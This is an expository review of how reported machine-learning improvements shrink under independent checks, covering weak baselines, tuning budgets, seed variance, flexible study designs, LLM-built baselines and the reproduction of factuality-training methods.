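They put authors in the same research group if those authors had written a paper together or shared a co-author, which gave 23 groups. They then used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results among possible sources.

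| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Research group | 31.0% |
| Data set | 11.2% |
| Particular combinations of group and classifier | 6.6% |
| Input measures, such as the length of the code | 5.2% |
| Classifier | 1.3% |
| Particular combinations of group and data set | 1.0% |
| Unexplained | 43.6% |

Most of the 42 studies were designed to compare classifiers (learning methods). The classifier accounted for 1.3% of the variation, while the research group accounted for more than twenty times as much.

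Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Comments on "Researcher Bias"*, objected that the analysis could not separate the effect of the research group from the effects of its data and input measures. Groups tend to reuse both, and 13 of the 23 had used only one family of data sets. If a group always works with easy data, its high scores could come from the group or from the data. The analysis assigns such shared variation to whichever source the analyst enters first. Shepperd and colleagues had entered the research group first because it explained 31.01% of the variation on its own, compared with 31.00% for the data set. The critics tried every order, and when they entered the data set first, it looked more important than the group.

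They then held the data constant by looking only at 126 results on bugs in Eclipse, a tool for programmers. The choice of input measures explained more of the variation in these results than the research group did. In *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* (2017), Shepperd, Hall and Bowes answered that this discarded 79% of the results and left only seven groups. They calculated that the research group accounted for just 3.6% of the variation in the Eclipse results, but for 21.2% in a larger subset of 351 results from 14 groups on NASA data, where the classifier accounted for 4.9%.

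The NASA figure is the better evidence because it covers more groups, all of which used the same kind of input measures. However, the NASA data consist of several data sets, and some groups may have worked with easier ones. The group probably matters, but its share could therefore be well below 31%.

Even a correct figure for how much variation the research group explains would not measure inventor advantage. If one group gets 0.5 with both an old method and a new one, and another gets 0.3 with both, the research group explains all the variation, yet neither group has favoured either method. A group's results can be higher or lower with every method because of how it cleans its data, how skilled it is, or a scoring mistake.

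Inventor advantage would appear as unusually good results for a particular group with a particular classifier. The 6.6% for combinations of group and classifier (7.8% in the NASA data) is therefore a closer measure of it, and is larger than the share for the classifier itself. Part of that 6.6% is chance, because the analysis fits 33 separate adjustments for these combinations, and fitting that many to pure noise would account for nearly 3 of the 6.6 points. Shepperd and colleagues also sorted the classifiers into broad families, such as decision trees, and did not record which group had invented or promoted which. They mention an observation from the 1990s that many researchers are expert in their own "pet" algorithm and less so in others. Their figures fit that explanation, but a group that had trouble with one standard method would produce the same pattern.

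### Search engines and gains that do not add up

Other surveys check how good the baselines were. They are modelled on work in search engine research, where the records are unusually good. Since 1992 an American evaluation programme called TREC has published collections of documents with test queries, lists of the relevant documents, and the participating teams' scores. Anyone can therefore compare a later paper's score with those achieved when the collection was new.

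Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, compared results across papers from two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. A companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, gives the details for 108 papers. Most reported an improvement over their own baseline, and many called it statistically significant. Yet on ad-hoc retrieval, the standard task of ranking documents for a query, scores showed no upward trend over the decade. On one collection, the free search engine Terrier beat all but four of the results published since its release in 2005. Lin (2018) quotes the survey's conclusion that there was "no evidence that ad-hoc retrieval technology has improved" in a decade or more. Scores did rise on the task of finding the key web pages on a topic.

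A field can report a hundred improvements and make little progress, because the gains may overlap. Suppose ten techniques each improve a plain search engine by 5%, all by finding documents that use different words from the query. Each of the ten papers can accurately report a 5% gain over the plain engine, but an engine that already has one of the techniques will gain little from the other nine.

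Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, tested this directly by applying nine versions of techniques that reorder search results to cover several possible meanings of a query to 71 existing TREC entries. The most successful version significantly improved 18 of the 19 weakest entries but only 3 of the 10 strongest. Another version improved 8 of the 19 weakest and none of the strongest, and it made 2 of the strongest significantly worse. An inventor who tested that second version only on weak entries could have reported a real and significant gain that users of a good search engine would not see.

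Weak baselines were common, but Kharazmi and colleagues also found that many readers of the 2009 survey went too far in concluding that search had stopped improving. The survey's graphs showed searches that used only a short query alongside searches that used a long description of what the user wanted. The best original score on a graph commonly came from the long descriptions, so papers that used short queries had little chance of beating it. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared short queries only with short queries, a number of later papers beat the best original entries, and on two collections most of them did.

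Yang, Lu and colleagues repeated the first survey ten years later in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), for one TREC collection from 2004. Of 109 papers, 36 used a baseline that scored below the median of the original 2004 entries. In 65, even the best result was worse than that of RM3 at its default settings. RM3 is a standard method that adds words from the top documents to the query and searches again. The highest score among the 109 papers dated from 2009. Some of these papers had other aims, such as speed, so not every low score is a failure.

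A survey of this kind can show that a baseline was weak, but not whether the new method would have beaten a strong one, because the papers do not contain that comparison. Yang and colleagues made the comparison for five neural networks, using each one to re-rank the results of a well-tuned RM3. Four brought no significant improvement. The fifth, DRMM, raised average precision (a score that is highest when all the relevant documents come first) from 0.303 to 0.315. Its inventors had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, so about half of their gain remained with the stronger baseline.

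Lin, a co-author of that study, had argued in the 2018 article that enthusiasm for neural networks in search rested on weak baselines. In *The neural hype, justified!*, written a year later and posted online in 2021, Lin withdrew the criticism because of the progress made in the meantime. The survey confirmed that the early papers had used poor baselines, but that did not show whether neural networks would eventually be the better approach.

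### Low scores for old methods in graph learning

The largest survey of baselines concerns graph learning, in which programs learn from networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or scientific papers that cite one another. For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Martin Ritzert of Leipzig University used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. Ritzert then compared each result with the best one any earlier paper had reported for the same method on the same data.

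Of the individual results, 16.8% were significantly lower than a score already in print. The share of papers that gave at least one method too low a score is much higher, at 67.1%, but it overstates the problem because a single low score in a large table is enough for a paper to count. Some low scores are also due to chance. If a paper has 20 comparable scores and each has a 2.5% risk of looking too low by accident, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, and Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons.

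Many of these differences were large enough to change a paper's message. For example, a paper might report 80 points for an old method when another paper has already got 82 from it. If the best known method scores 84, the higher score halves the old method's apparent gap. The higher score closed at least half of the gap in 38.5% of the cases Ritzert examined, and in 75% of those on a group of tasks called the Long Range Graph Benchmark. The paper that introduced those tasks had reported a low score for a simple old network, the GCN. When other researchers, including Ritzert, tuned the GCN properly, it took first place on one of the tasks. Until then, the lead of graph Transformers had looked larger than it was.

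Low baseline scores were less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, whose organisers maintain a public ranking. Authors who use it can quickly look up the best score for an old method, so some of the weak baselines elsewhere may be due to authors not knowing that a better score existed.

The survey doesn't show why a particular score is low. Researchers may have tuned the old method badly, used a different version under the same name, or divided the data differently. Ritzert's program rejects clearly incompatible results but lets some other incompatible ones through. In a manual check of ten papers, 99.2% of the results it extracted were correct, but it missed more than a third of those it should have found.

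### Neural networks against standard solvers

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, could say more about causes because they read every paper themselves and knew the older methods well. They simulate plasmas and fluids at Princeton. The equations for fluid motion are too hard to solve exactly, so standard programs divide space into a grid and calculate an approximate solution step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

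McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair test of speed. First, the network and the standard program must be equally accurate or take equally long. Researchers often time the network against the very accurate program that produced its training data, although the network's answers are less accurate. That program could also run orders of magnitude faster on a coarser grid, with some loss of accuracy. Second, the standard program must be efficient for the equation being solved, since some programs are orders of magnitude slower than others.

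McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers that compared the speed of the two approaches on equations related to fluids, and 76 of these reported that machine learning was faster. Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one of the two conditions, 14 made a fair comparison and 2 were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper met a condition, they counted the condition as met. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

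They then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline. The table shows five of them.

| Problem | Published result for the neural network | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of a liquid in two dimensions | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| A substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
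| Burgers' equation, in another paper | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The standard method came out ahead in seven of the ten cases. In the other three, the network kept part of its lead, and a program that is seven times faster can still be very useful. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose much-cited papers on problems in one or two dimensions with simple shapes, not a random sample, so the proportion of seven in ten may not hold for the other 66.

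These gains are far larger than any that shrank in other retests, and the cause is partly different. In the studies of language models and recommender systems, inventors usually picked a reasonable baseline but tuned it too little. Here many picked the wrong program or ran it at higher accuracy than necessary. McGreivy and Hakim attribute some of this to lack of knowledge. Machine learning researchers are seldom experts in numerical methods, and even experts find it hard to predict which standard method will be fastest for a given equation. An inventor could easily have made the same mistake without meaning to favour the new method. But nearly all the published mistakes favoured machine learning, which McGreivy and Hakim attribute to incentives and to authors' choices about what to report.

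The evidence for selective reporting comes from a comparison with papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular type that specialists know to be slower than standard programs at this task. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard programs, 61 mentioned speed or cost in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 papers on the slower type, 5 did so, and only 7 reported the comparison anywhere. Researchers apparently tend not to report speed comparisons they expect to lose. Some may have had no interest in speed, so the difference may overstate the amount of selective reporting. Even so, any survey of published comparisons will find a higher share of wins for new methods than researchers actually obtained. The search for papers ended in April 2023, and practice may have changed since.

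### Reinforcement learning and the score before training

The baseline in the papers described so far is a rival method, but it can also be the same model before the new training. If that model's starting score is too low, the training seems to have achieved more than it did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) found this problem in research on reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a language model attempts many problems, a program rewards some of the answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. In 2025, several papers reported that this training worked with almost no information, for instance with a single training problem or random rewards.

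*Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, the version that Chandak and colleagues posted on an internet forum, covers seven such papers. Most of them gave the untrained model a score well below the one its developers or independent testers had published. In several, the trained model did worse than the untrained model did in a proper test. The low starting scores could come from simple faults, such as a limit that cut long answers short, an unsuitable setting for the randomness of the output, or a program that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use the expected format, which raises its score without making it better at mathematics.

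The gains reported in the paper on random rewards depend heavily on the model's starting score. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Chinese model, scored about 49% on the paper's test of 500 mathematics problems. Random rewards added 21.4 points and rewards for correct answers added 28.8, so random rewards seemed about three quarters as effective. But the untrained model had scored 64.3% in an independent evaluation, and two other research teams had measured 64.8% and 63.6%. From a starting score of 64.3%, random rewards add about 6 points and rewards for correct answers about 14, which makes random rewards less than half as effective.

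This calculation takes the score before training from one test set-up and the score after training from another. A reader on the forum pointed out that a better set-up might raise both scores by 15 points, in which case the reported gains would be right. Chandak and colleagues agreed that testing all the models the same way would be better, but as far as they knew, the inventors had not released the trained models. They argued that the burden of proof lay with the inventors, because if better test settings alone can produce the higher score, the papers have not shown that training improved the model's reasoning. The reader had first taken the post to mean that the papers were probably wrong, but eventually concluded that they gave too little evidence for their claims.

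In a later paper, *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) link the conflicting conclusions about reinforcement learning to how well the model suits the task before training. If they are right, a result obtained with one model on one set of mathematics problems may fail to appear with another model, even if everyone measures the starting score correctly.

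## Why gains shrink, and which checks prevent it

Surveys of published papers show that a method's lead often shrinks when other people measure it, but they seldom show why. There are at least five possible causes, none of which requires dishonesty. A check that exposes one cause can miss the others.

| Cause | Check that exposes it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The inventors tuned their own method more than the baseline | Give every method the same search budget | Search ranges that suit one method better than another |
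| The inventors reported a lucky run | Repeat the comparison with fresh random seeds and fresh data | A badly tuned baseline, which does badly every time |
| The inventors chose data sets and metrics that suit their method | Test the method on a study design that someone else drew up | Whether the method was meant for such data |
| The inventors run their own method more skilfully than the others | Have an expert run each method | How well ordinary users will do |
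| Journals print mostly wins | Publish neutral comparisons whatever they find | The neutral researchers' own choices |

### The arithmetic of searching

Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores under different settings and seeds follow the same normal distribution. A team that tries several settings and reports the best score will, on average, report one well above the mean.

| Settings tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
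|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If scores vary between tries with a standard deviation of one point of accuracy, a team that gives its own method 100 tries and the baseline one try will report a lead of about 2.5 points between two identical methods. A smaller difference in budget matters much less, since the expected lead is only 0.26 points if the baseline gets 50 tries.

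Part of the best score comes from good settings and will still be there when someone trains the method again. The rest is luck and will disappear. If σₛ is the spread in scores caused by the settings and σₗ the spread caused by luck, then

share of the gain that persists = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₗ²)

For example, if σₛ is 0.8 points and σₗ is 0.6, the combined spread is 1 point and 64% of the gain from searching persists. The next table compares two equally good methods, New with 100 tries and Old with 10. Scores are in points above the average setting.

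| | New | Old | Lead of New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 2.51 | 1.54 | 0.97 |
| Same settings, fresh seeds | 1.61 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Old also gets 100 tries, fresh seeds | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

Rerunning the comparison with fresh random seeds removes about a third of the false lead. The other two thirds will reappear whenever someone runs the inventors' code with the inventors' settings, so that kind of reproduction would seem to confirm most of the gain. The only way to remove this part is to search for Old's settings as thoroughly as the inventors searched for their own method's.

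Real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a few terrible settings often pull the average down, so the benefit of extra tries usually levels off sooner than in the first table. Researchers can estimate the real curve from the trials they have already run, as Lucic and colleagues did for image generators by repeatedly drawing results at random. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, replaced the random drawing with a formula:

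expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the scores v from the trials, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The bracketed term is the chance that v is the best of n draws. Suppose four trials scored 60, 70, 80 and 81. A researcher with one try should expect their average, 72.8, and one with two tries should expect 77.3 by the formula.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. The bias arises because the formula allows the same trial to come up twice. In the example, the six possible pairs of different trials have a higher average best score, 78.8. In a follow-up, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three estimators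 by how often each led to a wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. The two biased estimators led to the fewest errors, which suggests that a steady estimate can be more useful here than an unbiased one.

### What an equal budget should equalise

Dodge and colleagues used these curves to compare two programs that grade the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale, after trying 50 random settings of each. One was logistic regression, a simple statistical method that works on word counts, and the other was a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, but the network overtook it with more. The best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network.

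Two methods given the same number of tries can use very different amounts of computing. Training the network once took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while training the logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. At those speeds, ten tries of the network take as long as 250 tries of the logistic regression.

In a second comparison, Dodge and colleagues tested three ways to represent words in a sentiment classifier, this time measuring the budget in computing time. With less than two hours, the best choice was GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. With six hours to a day, the best choice was ELMo, a pretrained language model, with its parameters frozen, and with ten days it was ELMo with further training. Matthew Peters and colleagues had earlier found frozen parameters preferable, which was correct for a medium-sized budget.

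Neither measure is right for every purpose. Equal computing time suits a user who has a fixed amount of money to spend, but it also rewards whichever method has the more efficient software. Trials are easier to count, but giving each method the same number favours methods that need more computing per trial. Counting trials also ignores tuning done before the study began. Researchers know from years of experience with a popular method which settings are worth trying, while the inventors of a new method may have narrowed its ranges during months of development that they don't report. For these reasons Dodge and colleagues doubted that any simple method could make a comparison fair, and concentrated on getting researchers to report what they had done.

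Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much tuning lay behind some published results. The paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared a new model called DGEM with three older ones. A random search needed about 20 tries for DGEM's expected accuracy to match the published figure, but only two for the simplest baseline, which counts overlapping words. With more tries, all four models did substantially better than in the paper, and the leader changed with the number of tries, although the neural models were close together. These results fit the idea that the inventors had tuned their own model harder, but they don't prove it, because the paper did not report its search and Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search ranges themselves. Someone who tunes by hand may also need fewer tries than a random search.

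Readers could rarely check the tuning. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2018, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings were tried and only 8% reported the ranges searched.

Recent guidelines are stricter about tuning budgets. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) collects advice from a network of researchers who study how to choose and tune algorithms. It recommends identical tuning budgets and, ideally, as much attention to the baseline as to the new method, including any tuning by hand. For new tuning methods, it suggests a comparison with plain random search given two, four or ten times the resources.

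An inventor who cannot decide whether to equalise trials or computing time can give the baseline at least as much of both. If the new method still wins, the result is convincing because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, more tuning of the winner won't overturn it. If the new method loses, the cause may be the methods themselves, the difference in budget or both. The obstacle is the computing time required, since 50 trials of some recommender systems would have taken most of a year.

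### Fresh seeds are not enough

Researchers usually guard against luck by training each method with several random seeds and reporting the average. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the luck this captures. They used two image tasks, two text tasks and one immunology task. For each source of chance, such as the starting values of the parameters or the order of the training examples, they trained a model 200 times, varying only that source.

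Scores varied most when Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the examples used for training and testing. Changing the starting values, as researchers commonly do when they change the seed, generally produced less than half as much variance. When the team repeated a 200-trial tuning search 20 times, the final scores varied by chance about as much as they did with new starting values.

Much of the variation due to data comes from the limited size of the test set. If a program labels 85% of photographs correctly, the choice of 1,000 test photographs alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points. That choice affects two programs tested on the same photographs in partly the same way, so the difference between their scores is usually more reliable than either score. But a lead of half a point on one test set may still not carry over to new photographs,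 however many random seeds the team has tried. Bouthillier and colleagues found that, on the tasks with a published record of progress, the total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one best result to the next.

A thorough comparison would repeat everything, including the search for settings, with new data each time. For 100 measurements, that took 1,070 hours of computing in their experiments. Tuning once and then making 100 measurements with the same settings took 21 hours. The drawback of the cheaper procedure is that all the runs share whatever luck there was in the one search. If V is the variance of a single run, k the number of runs and ρ the correlation between them, then

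variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

Only the first term shrinks as k grows. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs, the average of 100 runs is about as precise as the average of nine independent ones.

Varying more things between runs makes their results less correlated and takes no extra computation. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting values, even an unlimited number of runs was at best as informative as two full repetitions, which include the tuning. When they varied everything except the tuning, the runs were as informative as 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task.

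They then simulated pairs of methods to see how often common rules give the wrong answer. They called an improvement meaningful if the new method would beat the old one in at least 75% of runs.

| Rule for declaring the new method better | Declares a winner when the methods are equal | Misses a meaningful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| It leads by a typical published gain in one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
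| It leads by a typical published gain in the average of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| It wins often enough over 50 paired runs to pass a statistical test | about 5% | about 30% |

Comparing single runs would lead researchers to discard many good ideas and accept some useless ones. Averaging 50 runs doesn't help if they still require a large fixed lead, because most meaningful improvements are smaller than that. Counting how often the new method wins works much better. But all three rules deal only with chance, so researchers can't use them to detect a badly tuned baseline.

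### Making a useless method look good

The choice of data sets and metrics is harder to measure than tuning or luck, because papers seldom mention the alternatives. Jelizarow, Guillemot and colleagues (2010) studied it in *Over-optimism in bioinformatics* by recording everything they tried while developing a method to classify patients by gene activity. They tried to improve an established statistical technique by using a database of which genes work together. The idea was plausible but did not reduce the error rate.

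The team then showed that they could have published the method as a success anyway. They had four data sets, with between 22 and 286 patients, and 12 ways of selecting the genes to analyse. They had also thought of ten variants of the method during development. That gave them 480 combinations to pick a favourable result from, before choosing which competing methods to include. Each of these choices could make the method seem superior, and picking the best variant had the largest effect.

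Fitting a method to the test data during development is the hardest source of over-optimism for a reader to detect, because a paper normally describes the final version of a method and says little about the versions its inventors dropped. Boulesteix and colleagues called it probably the most subtle source. Inventing a method involves trial and error, so there is no clear point at which improving it turns into fitting it to the test data. Jelizarow and colleagues concluded that inventors should show that their method is better on data that played no part in its development.

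Neutral researchers have similar freedom. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took the results of a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, and asked how the ranking would have changed with other reasonable choices. They varied four things:

- the data sets (all 18, or one of eight subsets with, for example, many or few patients);
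- the measure of success (two options);
- the treatment of cases where a method crashed and gave no score (four options);
- the way of combining scores across data sets (four options).

These make 9 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 288, versions of the study. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four others came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, was included as a reference point and came third in some versions, even though it ignores all information about the individual patient. Ten of the 13 methods finished last or tied for last at least once.

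Since no honest researcher would try all 288 versions and report the best, Nießl and colleagues also imitated one who starts from the published design and considers one choice at a time, keeping whichever option most helps a favourite method. Each change would have been easy to defend in a paper. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from any version this way, and 11 of the 13 needed no more than two changes.

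The measure of success and the data sets affected the ranks most, and the treatment of crashes generally affected them least. Ranks can change by several places when scores are close, so these results don't mean that the methods are interchangeable. One method, which uses only ordinary clinical information such as a patient's age, came first or second in about half of all versions.

### Four methods on a rival's design

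Both experiments show what researchers could do. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) examined real papers in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, to explain the drop that Buchka and colleagues had found when neutral teams compared methods. They took two methods for the same task and tested each with the study design (data sets, competing methods and measures of success) that the other's inventors had used. They did this for two tasks in biology, with four methods in total.

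The first task was to sort cancer patients into groups with different forms of a disease, using several kinds of molecular data. PINSPlus and NEMO are methods for this. The inventors of PINSPlus had tested it on 34 data sets against three competitors, and judged it only by whether the groups differed significantly in survival. The inventors of NEMO had tested it on ten data sets against nine competitors (two of which Nießl and colleagues could not get to run), using four main measures, two of them about clinical features such as tumour stage.

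The second task was to find genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. The methods were SFMEB and MBCdeg, and both teams of inventors had relied mainly on simulated data, where the right answer is known. The score runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | On its inventors' design | On the rival's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | First of four | Fourth of eight at best, and near the bottom on two of four measures |
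| NEMO | First or tied for first on three of four measures | First of four |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Below every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good in most settings, with some failures that its inventors discussed | Below every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the rival's design. Nießl and colleagues then swapped the parts of each design separately. For the two gene methods, changing the data greatly affected the rankings, while changing the competitors hardly mattered. PINSPlus ranked first on survival with its inventors' data, whichever competitors and survival measure the team used, but was among the worst with the other data.

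That is surprising, because both sets of cancer data came from the same public archive and contained the same kinds of measurement. All ten cancer types in NEMO's design were also among the 34 in the PINSPlus design. PINSPlus found significant differences in survival for nine of those ten when it was run on its inventors' versions of the data. The versions differed mainly in how the two teams had cleaned and filtered the data, a step that many readers would skip over but that seems to have determined whether PINSPlus looked like the best method or a poor one.

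This pattern partly supports an innocent explanation. If the inventors had won by running their competitors badly, using another team's choice of competitors should have removed much of the lead, and it did not. The test is imperfect because some competitors appeared in both designs. The data may have mattered so much because the methods are meant for different conditions. SFMEB's main selling point is that it needs no normalisation, a step that makes samples comparable and can go wrong. Its inventors included simulations in which normalisation is difficult. The rival's simulations did not test this strength, but in five of those 24 settings, where a large share of the genes differed and mostly in the same direction, SFMEB clearly beat its competitors.

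The gains may also have shrunk partly because Nießl and colleagues were not experts in any of the four methods. They kept the inventors' settings where they could and fixed all their choices before seeing any results, which protects against favouritism but not against poor choices. The inventors of PINSPlus, for example, might have prepared the new data differently.

A mistake in the SFMEB paper is also evidence against deliberate bias. SFMEB's inventors miscalculated some of the scores because of a default software option. The errors favored the competing methods, and SFMEB's lead was clearer after Nießl and colleagues corrected them.

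Even so, the experiment can't rule out that some inventors chose data on which they had already seen their method win, since their papers could look the same if they had chosen the data for good scientific reasons. The case of NEMO, the only method that held up, suggests that this may have happened. Its inventors had tested it on a design they had published a year earlier for a general comparison, so they could not easily have adapted the design to the new method. Nießl and colleagues liken using such a design to registering a study in advance.

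Four methods are too few to show much about research in general. Even if they had been a random sample, three declines out of four would be compatible with a true rate of decline anywhere from about 19% to 99%. But the team searched informally for papers with public code that still ran, in a programming language they knew, and stopped after finding two for each task. Inventors who publish working code may be more careful than average. Some decline is also likely for any method that became known because it did well on one set of tests.

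For someone choosing a method, the size of the decline matters more than the reason for it. SFMEB had a real lead on data like its inventors', but that lead mostly disappeared on data like the rival's, whether or not anyone was biased. Nießl and colleagues therefore suggest that inventors also test the finished method on at least one design from another team's paper. This takes little work when the other team has published its code.

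### Experts and neutral comparisons

A borrowed design doesn't help if the people using it run some methods badly. One remedy is to involve the inventors of every method, either as co-authors or in an organised challenge where each team runs its own program. Asking inventors to check how others have run their method takes less effort. Evidence from recommender systems supports involving people who know the methods well, since people with experience of the Netflix Prize got far better results from old methods than other researchers had.

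Expert results can also mislead because most users aren't experts, and a method that works only when its inventors use it is less useful to them than its best score suggests. A comparison by experts shows what the methods can do, but one by competent non-experts is arguably a better guide for these users. Good instructions and automatic tuning narrow the gap between expert and non-expert results, and Nießl and colleagues recommend that inventors supply both.

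Neutral comparisons counter journals' bias towards wins, provided that someone publishes them whatever they find. But neutral researchers still have a lot of freedom, as the 288 versions of the survival study show. They may also prefer some results to others, because a paper is more exciting if it finds a clear winner or shows that a famous method is no better than an old one. Readers can look up which methods the researchers have published on before, but this only partly reveals their sympathies.

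Researchers can limit their own freedom by registering the design before they see any results and explaining every later change. They can also report how the ranking changes under other reasonable choices, as Nießl and colleagues did. Registration doesn't prevent someone from picking a favourable design, so it works best when another team designs the comparison. Evidence that these safeguards work is still thin and comes largely from single cases, such as NEMO and the one preregistered study among the 69 on SMOTE. That study was also the only one of the 69 that didn't rank its own method first.

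### Baselines built by a language model

Most of these checks take expert time, which reviewers rarely have. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, published in October 2026, tests whether a language model can take over part of the work. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the data from 36 prediction tasks for which papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals had used deep learning. The model wrote a program for each task and had 30 minutes to run it on ordinary processors, without any pretrained parameters. It made five independent attempts at each task.

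The researchers scored the results by how much of the published performance the baseline recovered:

strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep learning − trivial)

The trivial predictor always gives the same answer, such as the most common category, or follows a fixed rule. If it gets 50% right and the published deep learning model gets 90%, a baseline that gets 88.2% recovers 95.5% of the gap between them, so its strength is 95.5%. The median strength over the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The mean was 85.7%, because the baselines did badly on a few tasks, recovering less than half of the gap on six. All six required working from raw sequences or molecular structures, but the baselines did well on some other tasks of that kind.

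These figures are slightly inflated. They exclude 23 of the 180 attempts, which produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but leaves the median unchanged. The word "simple" is also not quite accurate, because the instructions asked for a reasonable baseline, not a simple one, and 47 of the 157 successful programs used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. In most tasks the model had access to the score it had to match, and its training data may have included some of the task data.

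A smaller experiment on nine tasks eases the last two worries. The researchers masked the published scores in the text they supplied, and the median strength was still 88%. When they also withheld the training data, the median fell to 17%, which would be odd if the model had simply memorised the answers.

A high strength doesn't show that a paper exaggerated. The baseline may recover 95% of the gap above a trivial predictor on a task where an older method already recovered 90%, and the paper may have reported this. The last few percent can matter in practice, and some papers had other aims, such as explaining how a gene works. The study compares the new baselines with published scores, without retraining the deep learning models under the same budget, and it uses a single data split for each task. Its results are best read as a quick test of whether a paper's baseline is strong enough. On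 the 12 tasks where the automatic baseline matched or beat the published model, a reviewer would have good reason to ask the inventors what the added complexity achieves.

More computing might make the test stricter. On the nine tasks of the smaller experiment, four of which are also among the main 36, the average strength rose from 88% with a single attempt to 96% when the model could keep improving its program for five hours. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. Also, in two of the longer attempts, the model used the published scores to estimate how well it was doing.

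## Safety and alignment techniques under independent reproduction

A claim that a method makes language models safer or more truthful is harder to check than a perplexity score, because researchers often have no agreed measure of either quality and each team can pick its own. A safety method can also make a model less useful. For example, a model that declines every question never gives a false answer, but it doesn't help its users. A paper that proposes a safety method therefore has to show both that the model is safer and that it is still useful, and a reproduction may confirm only one of these claims.

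In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments behind five methods for training language models to be factual, none of which they had invented. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, then applied all five to the same model.

### Five rewards for factual answers

To score a long answer, a program splits it into separate claims and looks for evidence for each one on the web or in Wikipedia. If the answer makes T claims and S of them have support, its precision is S/T. A model can get perfect precision by making a single safe claim, so researchers often combine precision (P) with recall (R), which compares S with K, the number of facts they assume a reader wants:

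P = S/T, R = min(1, S/K), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

Each of the five methods first trains a model on example answers and then adjusts it with a reward or a preference for some answers over others.

- FLAME, proposed by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trains the model on its own answers to factual questions and then favours answers with higher precision.
- FactAlign, proposed by Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, favours answers with a high F1@100 and sentences in which every claim has support.
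- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, with further points for format and for accurate reasoning.
- FactGRPO, proposed by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewards S/(T + 1) and adds a bonus if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, writes the estimate into the prompt, and rewards correct answers and appropriate refusals.

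| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced | Main difference in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, factual precision of biographies, gain over standard training | +5.6 | +2.6 | Substitute reward models |
| FLAME, win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% | Substitute reward models, newer judge |
| FactAlign, F1@100, retrained | +24.8 | −2.64 | No general-purpose training data |
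| FactAlign, F1@100, inventors' released model | +7.3 | +2.68 | New test questions |
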